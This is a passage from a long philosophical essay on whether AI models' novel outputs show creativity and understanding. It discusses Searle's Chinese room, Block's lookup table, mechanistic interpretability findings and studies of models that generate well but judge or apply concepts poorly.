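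On the ability view, a single picture is not enough evidence for the first premise. Even a selection of the best pictures is less informative than the share of good and varied images among all attempts. Albalak and colleagues came close to measuring this when they counted new, good and distinct responses to the same prompt. Repeated success makes luck an unlikely explanation, which supports premise R2 in the argument for reliability. It gives little support to U4, because the patch formula can also succeed repeatedly.

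A creative ability also doesn't have to be dependable. Pearson and colleagues set no minimum rate of success, and a poet may throw away nine poems for every one worth keeping. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that creativity is an intellectual virtue because knowledge could not advance without it, even though only a small proportion of the beliefs it produces may be true.

### Creativity tests

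Psychologists' tests of creativity mostly score products, so a high score can't establish understanding any more than the standard definition can. The Alternate Uses task asks for as many uses as possible for an ordinary object, such as a brick. In 2023 Jennifer Haase and Paul Hanel gave it to several chatbots and concluded that the chatbots had reached human-level creativity. That year Erik Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 the verbal part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which includes a similar exercise. It scores answers for fluency (roughly, how many ideas there are), flexibility (how varied they are) and originality (how unusual they are). Langland-Hassan reports that GPT-4 took the test eight times and that its best performance matched or beat the best of 24 undergraduates on all three.

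Taking the best of eight sessions favours the model, and so does scoring the number of ideas, since a chatbot never gets tired or bored. Langland-Hassan also argues that the test questions could not have been in the training data because they are under copyright, but copyright does not reliably keep text out of training data. Ventura cites work from 2026 on extracting whole books from language models.

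GPT-4 is several generations old, and more recent results depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. Newer models beat crowd workers at inventing alien creatures in AlienBench, but did worse than New Yorker fiction when Saakyan and colleagues had professional writers judge their phrases. Changing the prompt could also raise an AlienBench score sharply, so the score reflects both the model and the prompt.

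There is nothing awkward about saying that the Torrance tests are valid only for people. Langland-Hassan thinks there is, and that anyone who denies GPT-4's creativity must either say this or call the tests invalid. A doctor can learn something about a patient's general health from a weak grip because grip strength and health tend to go together in people. A bench vice would score very highly on the same test, but its score would not indicate health. Similarly, listing uses for a brick is informative about students if those who do well at it also tend to do creative work elsewhere. Researchers would have to test separately whether that holds for models, by comparing many models' scores with the quality of their other work.

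## What is understanding, and what could show it in a model?

Gaut treats understanding as part of creativity but leaves open what understanding is. Most philosophers agree that understanding takes more than knowing facts, since somebody can memorise the date of every battle in a war without seeing why one led to the next. They disagree about what else it takes, and therefore about what would count as evidence of it in a machine.

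### Three accounts

For Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding also requires a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm similarly describes it as seeing how the parts of something fit together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from accounts of this kind. Suppose a language model has diagnosed preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. On Kvanvig's or Grimm's account, one would check whether the diagnosis fits what the model writes about the disease's causes, complications and treatment, or look for the links inside the network. But if "grasp" means a conscious experience of seeing how things fit together, no test of the links will show whether a model has it.

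Alison Hills treats understanding why something happened as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a bridge fell can follow another person's explanation, give one of their own, work out from the causes that the bridge would fall, and do the same for a slightly different bridge. Testers can give a model these tasks. But Hills also requires the right beliefs, and some philosophers deny that models have beliefs.

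On Henk de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they know how to use. One sign of this skill is seeing roughly what the theory implies without calculating. For example, someone skilled with the molecular theory of gases sees at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A tester following de Regt would describe an unfamiliar set-up to a model and ask which theory applies and roughly what will happen. Exact answers to textbook problems would be weaker evidence of understanding, because a model could get them by applying a formula.

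The same output can therefore be stronger evidence of understanding on one account than on another. When DALL-E used an avocado's pit as a chair's cushion, it linked a part of the fruit to a part of the chair, which is slight evidence of the kind Kvanvig and Grimm want. It is hardly any evidence on Hills's account, since DALL-E could not explain its choice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no agreed definition of understanding, and notes that a machine may understand on some accounts but not on those that require a satisfactory internal model of the world. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately in many kinds of task, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. According to that paper, language models show substantial abstraction and transfer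 between tasks but lack human-like understanding.

### Three arguments that behaviour is not enough

In 1980 John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a large rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which Searle can't read. By following the rules, he matches the shapes of the symbols and passes back other symbols, which turn out to be excellent answers. The argument runs:

1. The person in the room gives answers as good as a native speaker's by following rules about the shapes of symbols.
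2. The person does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same rules has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
- Conclusion: running the right program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known reply rejects the third premise. It says that the person is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. This is hard to settle because both sides rely on intuition, which is a poor guide to a system as large as a language model. A model with eight billion parameters needs roughly sixteen billion arithmetic steps for each token, which is a word or part of a word.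 At one step per second, a person would take about 500 years to produce one token, and what they noticed along the way would tell us little about the system as a whole.

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine, often called Blockhead, that converses by looking up each reply in a giant table. A typed conversation of limited length can take only finitely many forms, so programmers could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine would then pass any conversational test of that length, but it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table. Block concluded that whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

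Critics reply that nobody could build the machine because its table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Even if only ten choices were sensible at each position, there would be $10^{100}$ sequences, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the table be conceivable, and it seems right about what "intelligent" means. But the size matters a great deal to the question of evidence, because a table that cannot exist cannot explain how any actual model behaves.

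In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models do not learn meaning because of how they are trained. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to communicate. A model's training data contain only the words, and they argue that nothing can learn such a relation from one side alone. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus does well at small talk, but when the other islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never come across bears or sticks.

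van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat this argument alongside Searle's and Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", which asks how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun also deny that language models understand, because the models lack grounding in experience of the world.

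The main objection is to the third premise. People write about the world, so their words reflect some of its structure, and a system may have to reconstruct part of that structure to predict the words well enough. Part of the meaning of a word such as "bachelor" also lies in its links to other words. The second premise is also less accurate now, since many models also learn from images, and developers reward them for answers that a program has checked. None of this gives a model communicative intentions, which Bender and Koller would say are the main thing it lacks.

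### Does novelty defeat the lookup table?

Block's imaginary table would contain every sensible sentence, including those nobody has written yet, so a novel output can't rule it out. We can rule it out because it would be impossibly large. A novel output does rule out a table that could exist, one that stores only training examples, and the Skill-Mix count was an attempt to show this for GPT-4.

Defeating that table does not establish understanding, because a system can lack understanding in many other ways. It might follow recipes, combine rough rules of thumb or join patches, as the small image networks did. If $E$ is the output and $U$ the hypothesis that the system understands, then

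$$P(E\mid\text{not }U)=P(E\mid\text{table})\,P(\text{table}\mid\text{not }U)+P(E\mid\text{other})\,P(\text{other}\mid\text{not }U).$$

Suppose that a system without understanding is equally likely to be a lookup table or something else, such as a recipe or shortcut, and that either would produce a good but familiar output 80% of the time. If a system that understands would also do so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the output is no evidence of understanding. Now suppose the output is new, which reduces the table's chance of producing it to zero but leaves the other chances unchanged. The probability without understanding falls to 40%, and the ratio rises to 2. The new output is therefore evidence of understanding, but the ratio can't rise above 2 until someone also rules out recipes and shortcuts.

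### Looking inside

If what matters is how a machine produces its answers, one option is to try to work out what computations a trained network performs, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. This could answer Block's objection but not Searle's. A person with a rule book could carry out any computation that researchers find in a network, so if Searle is right, no such finding can show understanding.

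Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal evidence. The lowest level is having concepts. At each stage of processing, a network's activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in that space, which researchers call features, seem to stand for particular things. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to photographs and to descriptions in several languages. To check that the model used the feature, they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

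The next level is keeping track of facts. Some facts are fixed links between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, while others change as the model reads. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many discs. The model received neither the rules nor any picture of the board. The researchers also kept a quarter of the possible games out of its training data, yet it gave legal moves in those games too. Neel Nanda and colleagues then recovered the state of all 64 squares from the model's activity with near-perfect accuracy, using a weighted sum for each possible state of a square. When researchers altered this internal record of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

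This is fairly direct evidence against Bender and Koller's third premise, since the model reconstructed what the symbols were about from the symbols alone. However, an Othello transcript determines the whole position, while ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers see and know. The model also seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

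The highest level of understanding is having a principle that unifies many facts. The evidence for it is a circuit, a group of model components that together carry out one general procedure.

### From memorising sums to computing them

The clearest example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock face with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are only 12,769 such sums. The researchers gave the network some of them with their answers, but no rule for working them out.

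The model soon got every training example right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect from a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In these runs, it happened only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours simple solutions. Other researchers have produced grokking without such a penalty.

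When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it was adding angles. It turns each number $a$ into the angle $2\pi ka/113$, where $k$ is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/113$, it combines the two numbers with the school formula

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching formula for the sine. A full turn of the circle brings the angle back to where it began, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

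$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.

Summing over several values of $k$ helps because a single value barely separates the correct answer from the next-best one. For 55 + 71 with $k=1$, the correct answer 13 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.9985, so a little noise could reverse their order. With $k=20$, the score for 14 drops to 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for both values of $k$ gives 13 a total of 2, while the next-highest totals, for 7 and 19, are 1.87. This widens the lead from 0.0015 to 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of $k$.

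At different points in training, they also disabled the circuit to measure how well memorised answers worked on their own, and disabled everything else to measure how far the circuit had developed. The circuit was forming gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy on those sums jumped later, as the penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

Correct answers to new sums are excellent evidence that the network uses a general procedure. A network that had only memorised answers would get an unseen sum right about once in 113 guesses, so a single correct answer favours the circuit over memorisation by roughly 113 to 1. One can still doubt whether a general procedure amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this procedure meets the main conditions in the literature, because it relies on true geometrical relations, unifies thousands of facts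 and extends to new ones. On Hills's account the network falls short, since it cannot explain a sum or follow an explanation. De Regt would also expect a skilful user of theories to choose which one to apply, and the network has no such choice.

Larger models contain comparable circuits. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also by Queloz and Beckmann, describes a 2026 finding by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for plain addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 into February. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced how a pregnant patient's symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, which led the model to suggest that the doctor ask about disturbed vision. When they suppressed the feature, the model instead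 suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

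They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. A network that had worked out Newton's mechanics should have needed little help, but its forces were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, they had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. Here is Newton's law, followed by one of the five:

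$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},\qquad F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)).$$

The second formula does not depend on the distance $r$ between planet and sun. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues had similar results with Othello. Models that nearly always chose legal moves adapted poorly to new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more discs. The models tended to treat different positions as alike if the same next moves were legal in both. These results are consistent with the discovery of an internal board, because the tests examined how a model learns a new task, and a model can contain a board without using it for that task.

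The orbit result shows, as Kepler already had, that excellent predictions do not require Newton's law. It doesn't show that networks cannot find the law, and part of the failure came from how the data were prepared. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Its internal map of space was so rough that a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, and a network can hardly find a law about distance without a decent map.

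Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise in training. When they gave the network 100 past positions, they could read the measurements of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998). When they gave it only two, all that Newtonian mechanics requires, they could read the force instead (about 0.999). Judged by predictive accuracy, the network that encoded Kepler's ellipses ranked above the one that encoded Newton's force.

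Calling the second network "Newtonian" may overstate what it learned. All of its training orbits had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The network receives positions as input, so being able to read a function of position from it is a modest result. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds only what the researchers already know to look for. They argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of how the world works. They expect that a network with the real law would do better in situations far from its training, but they did not test this.

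### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures over many generations by choosing those they liked. One network from the site draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters to reduce error, to train a second network with an equivalent layout to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical. Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it, with separate parts for the outline, eyes and mouth. The second network's internal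 patterns are irregular, and the symmetry appears only at the very end.

Changing a single parameter in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such a change in the copy smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy an "imposter" and suspect that large models may have the same fault, with separate mechanisms for what should be one idea. In their example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers on all three attempts, but got the sum wrong each time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese.

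This makes Block's point with a real machine. The two networks give the same colour for every pixel, but they differ in what one could make from them next. How far the point extends to large models is uncertain. A model that must handle very many kinds of sum is under strong pressure to reuse a general method, whereas a network that only has to copy one picture is under no such pressure to find its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural signs of the fault become subtler or vanish in larger models, although they think the fault itself may remain.

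Ordinary training doesn't have to produce such disorder. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that rewards the one being trained for keeping its internal patterns regular enough to compress. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had much tidier internal patterns. On division modulo 97, the method reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. This is some evidence that internal order affects what a network can learn, although the network without the extra reward eventually reached the same accuracy.

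### Many mechanisms in one model

Large models use both principles and tricks, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines one pathway that puts the answer near 92 with another that gives its last digit as 5. Together, these crude shortcuts give 95. In another experiment, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

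A sound reasoning mechanism doesn't always determine a model's output. Some models contain a circuit that correctly distinguishes valid from invalid arguments by their form alone. But if the premises are absurd, as in "All apples are vegetations", mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh this circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument.

Neither success nor failure is a safe guide to what a model contains. A version of GPT-2 reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative, but partly by using the actors' names. A model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan gave legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map that Vafa and others reconstructed from its answers in 2024 was a tangle, and they concluded that the model was far from having learned the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, reports a highly faithful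 map inside the same model. Despite this map, the model navigated badly on some unfamiliar journeys because it lost track of its position.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* uses these findings to define understanding. By this definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". These are mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to get reliable results. The mechanisms must be present, the case must activate them correctly, and they must control the output. A model can therefore understand addition but not film reviews, or understand something only when it has room for intermediate steps.

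The definition lets researchers investigate the question, and answering it task by task fits the evidence much better than giving a single verdict on all language models. But by the same standard, a pocket calculator would seem to understand addition, since its circuits mirror the structure of arithmetic and control what it displays. Queloz and Beckmann designed the definition to guide trust, and it brings understanding close to reliability, which people usually treat as separate. Someone who follows Hills will also want explanations. Those who think understanding requires experience or communicative intentions will say the definition describes something other than understanding.

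Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models, because the leading ones are too complex to analyze completely. Queloz and Beckmann argue that examining how a model handles one type of task can be enough, without a complete account. But nobody has done even this limited examination for most of the new outputs that impress people.

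## Do models understand what they produce?

Most tests of understanding rely on behaviour alone. One easy test is to question a model about its own output, as a teacher might question a student who has handed in a surprisingly good essay. A student who wrote the essay unaided can usually explain it and distinguish its argument from a flawed version. If a model can't do the same with its output, that output is weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed.

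### Producing without judging

The first systematic test of this kind was *The Generative AI Paradox*. Its hypothesis concerns a task $t$, with a score $g$ for generating good answers and a score $u$ for understanding them:

$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Rightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon.$$

The hypothesis is that if a person and a model produce equally good answers, the person will understand such answers better, by more than a margin $\epsilon$. Suppose both write acceptable summaries 90% of the time. If the person can then pick the right summary from a list 95% of the time and the model only 70%, the hypothesis holds for any margin below 25 points. Such a gap means that good output is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, but it doesn't mean that the model understands nothing.

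The study measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model had to choose the correct answer from several candidates, on a task for which it had also written its own answers. In interrogative evaluation, it had to answer questions about something it had just written.

The researchers tested selective evaluation in language by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and logical inference. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were acceptable. On 10 datasets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing between them. This was true of both models on seven datasets.

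The gap grew when the wrong answers were more tempting. On XSUM, a collection of news articles with short summaries, GPT-4 chose the correct summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones belonged to other articles. The researchers made harder wrong summaries by swapping up to two names or similar details in the source article and having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. With these, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate.

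GPT-4 was therefore choosing between a human-written summary from the dataset and one in its own style. With five candidates or fewer, random guessing would have scored at least 20%, so a score of 19% suggests that something drew GPT-4 towards the wrong answers, possibly their style. When crowd workers compared GPT-4's answers with human ones, they also often preferred GPT-4's, because they were longer and more elegant. People still noticed the false details, so GPT-4 did fail, but it may have failed more because it put polish before accuracy than because it didn't understand the article.

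In the interrogative tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote passages and then made frequent mistakes on multiple-choice questions about them. People who read the same passages did better. GPT-4 wrote one story about three friends who build a house. When asked what the friends probably did on their last break before the house was finished, it answered that they sat on the raw framework, which would no longer have been exposed by then. Another of its answers was less clearly wrong. GPT-4 answered that the story mentions one sketch of the house by Bob, the architect. The researchers marked this wrong because the friends had spent years "sketching designs", but the story describes only one sketch that is clearly Bob's.

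The human side of the comparison is the study's weakest point. The standard for writing came from the datasets' original authors, while crowd workers did the choosing, so nobody measured the same person on both. The researchers also assumed, without testing this, that people would be nearly perfect at answering questions about their own writing. Most authors could probably answer simple questions about a page they had just written, but the comparison requires a measure of how often they make mistakes.

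The image tests provide even less evidence about the hypothesis. Midjourney made the pictures, while other systems, such as CLIP, chose between pictures and answered questions about them. Poor performance by those systems doesn't show that Midjourney lacks understanding. The researchers also assumed that people would be worse than Midjourney at making the images. In absolute terms, the judging systems often scored higher than Midjourney. On one set of difficult captions, the best judging system picked the fitting picture from a pair 85% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while Midjourney produced a fitting picture for 63% of the captions, even counting the best of four attempts.

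The language results also contain an exception. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for text that met exact conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh, it was often better at checking whether its text met the conditions than at meeting them. So models are better at producing answers than at judging them mainly when many different answers are acceptable.

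Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, found a similar gap in open-ended work. Three GPT models produced more novel uses for a brick and a newspaper than 100 people did, and GPT-4o's uses were about as appropriate as the people's. But the models were worse than people at selecting the most creative idea from several.

### Why exams work for people

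In *The Generative AI Paradox*, models' understanding lags behind what they can produce. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead question what exam scores show about understanding. Developers test language models with exams written for people and treat a high score as a sign that the model understands the subject. But an exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and it is not obvious why passing it should show anything about the rest.

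According to Mancoridis and colleagues, questions can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that accepts or rejects each possible example, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

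$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have the right interpretation.

Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: the correct one, the 5-8-5 view, and the view that any three-line poem will do. Then one question, whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is a keystone, because only people with the correct view will answer no. But a program that checks only whether the second line has seven syllables would also reject the poem and pass, although it would accept a poem with lines of 2, 7 and 11 syllables. No person thinks of haikus like that, so nobody designing an exam for people would have guarded against this mistake.

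Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept. Human exams are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. A high score still predicts success on more questions of the same kind, but it may not predict success on other tasks, which is usually what the user wants.

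### Explaining without applying

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, write their own examples under set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

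In the best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o filled in "soft", making the third line "Lies a lonely cat, sitting soft". When asked, it correctly said that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the neighbouring lines may have caused the error.

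Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the published failure rates, or "potemkin rates", were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first rate is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 mean "no better than chance". A rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5% of the judgements were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

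The averages hide large differences between subjects. Here are the plain error rates, averaged over the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were much better at judging examples than at writing them, while for psychological biases the reverse was true. One study therefore found both the gap described in *The Generative AI Paradox* and its opposite, and the type of task probably explains much of the difference. The game theory examples were tables of payoffs, which a program checked against requirements such as having exactly four outcomes of a certain kind and no repeated number. For psychological biases, the models wrote prose, and experts decided whether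 it fitted the bias.

Suppose the models could properly use half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To define 94.2% correctly overall, they must also have correctly defined about 88% of the concepts they could not use. A correct definition would then be at most about 1.1 times (1/0.88) as likely for a concept a model could use as for one it could not, so it would be almost no evidence that the model could use the concept.

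### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five genuine and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the model that wrote it, in a separate query, and asked whether it was genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so about 2% of the time.

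Another procedure needed no human graders. When a model had answered an exam question correctly, it wrote and answered five related questions. It then graded its own answers, along with versions into which it had deliberately put a small error. A grade counted as wrong if the model rejected its own answer or accepted a version with an error. Guessing would again get half the grades wrong, and the models got about 31% wrong. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong.

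Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on potemkins because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken when the two disagree, and a model might also approve its own wrong answers, which the procedure would miss. The rate is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. The grading instructions required the model to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct", reasoning included, so a model could reject an answer over a trivial flaw. It might also have failed to insert an error when asked to, and correctly approved the result. The procedure does show that a model's review of its own work can be a poor safeguard.

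### How much of the failure is real?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that people also have potemkins. Students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding the subject, and plenty of people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. This is a good objection to using a definition as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues had already granted that a keystone might need more than one question, since nobody would say a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing them use it. They repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements of examples. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to judge the next ten examples correctly.

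That reply is weaker than it sounds, because ten out of ten is a hard standard. A model that judges 95% of examples correctly would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. It also leaves the main gap in the study unfilled, which is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. To the worry that the tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues answered with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Such examples show that some of the failures were strange. They don't show how many were. The LessWrong post, which is otherwise critical, guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and that seems likely. (The post's own figures for writing and editing are too low, because it halved all three rates.)

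Some failures may have had little to do with the concept being tested. In the literary tasks, a model might have to write an example of a paradox without any adverbs, or one whose first word begins with M. Missing such a condition is a failure to follow instructions, and a person who knows what a paradox is could easily do the same. Several of the literary concepts, such as slant rhyme and the haiku's syllable count, also depend on sound. Models receive words as tokens, which don't directly represent sounds, just as they don't directly represent the letters in "strawberry". Differently worded prompts might also have produced better answers.

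The labels are another weak point. For psychological biases, the test used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three experts judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the correct answer. One post came from a young man upset by his girlfriend's secrecy about her phone. The experts had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", which means assuming that others are more selfish than oneself, and reasonable people could disagree about that. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the experts 41% of the time on such posts but erred only 9% of the time in game theory, where the answers can be determined mathematically. Five of the other six models also did worst on the posts, though most models misjudged about a fifth or more of the examples even in game theory.

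Faulty labels can also distort tests with definite answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined apparent failures on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks. Automatic graders had wrongly rejected other answers. An apparent gap between what a model can explain and what it can do may therefore shrink when the answer key is corrected.

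None of these criticisms explains away the rhyme example or GPT-4's 19%, but they make the headline rates poor estimates of how often models misunderstand a concept rather than fail a task that involves it.

### Opposite gaps and one shared lesson

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, models could write a good answer but not recognise one. In the ABAB case, GPT-4o recognised that a rhyme it had just written was bad. These results would be puzzling if writing and judging relied on a single understanding of the subject.

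This unevenness is less puzzling if a model learns these tasks partly separately. Training text contains many definitions and fluent stories but few payoff tables with four specified outcomes. A model tends to be good at whatever its training covered well, whether producing, explaining or judging. People are uneven too (many drivers can't explain how a clutch works), but their abilities are usually more closely linked. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, people's scores for writing and choosing rose together more steeply across the datasets than GPT-4's did.

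The studies all give evidence against assuming that a correlation found in people also holds for models. This weakens premise U4, that a system without understanding would be unlikely to produce the output, because U4 is plausible on the basis of what we know about people. It weakens R3 more directly, because R3 assumes that the capability behind an impressive output also serves for related work. Exams written for people have the same limitation when models take them. A law firm can learn something useful from a model's bar exam result, but it still has to test the model on the work it will do.

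### Have the gaps closed?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the models in the potemkin study are more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published results from rerunning either test on the leading models of 2026. Most newer studies that looked for similar gaps still found them, although the gaps are sometimes small in the strongest models.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest successor to the potemkin study and has the same lead author. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from general knowledge, medicine and finance. Each model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 at recognising its own valid examples and 0.69 at recognising its own invalid ones. If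 chance means being right half the time, it contradicted itself in about 7% and 16% of cases. GPT-4o did much worse in the earlier study, at 32%, but the concepts were different, and o3-mini had already done better than GPT-5.2 does here, so the comparison doesn't establish a steady improvement.

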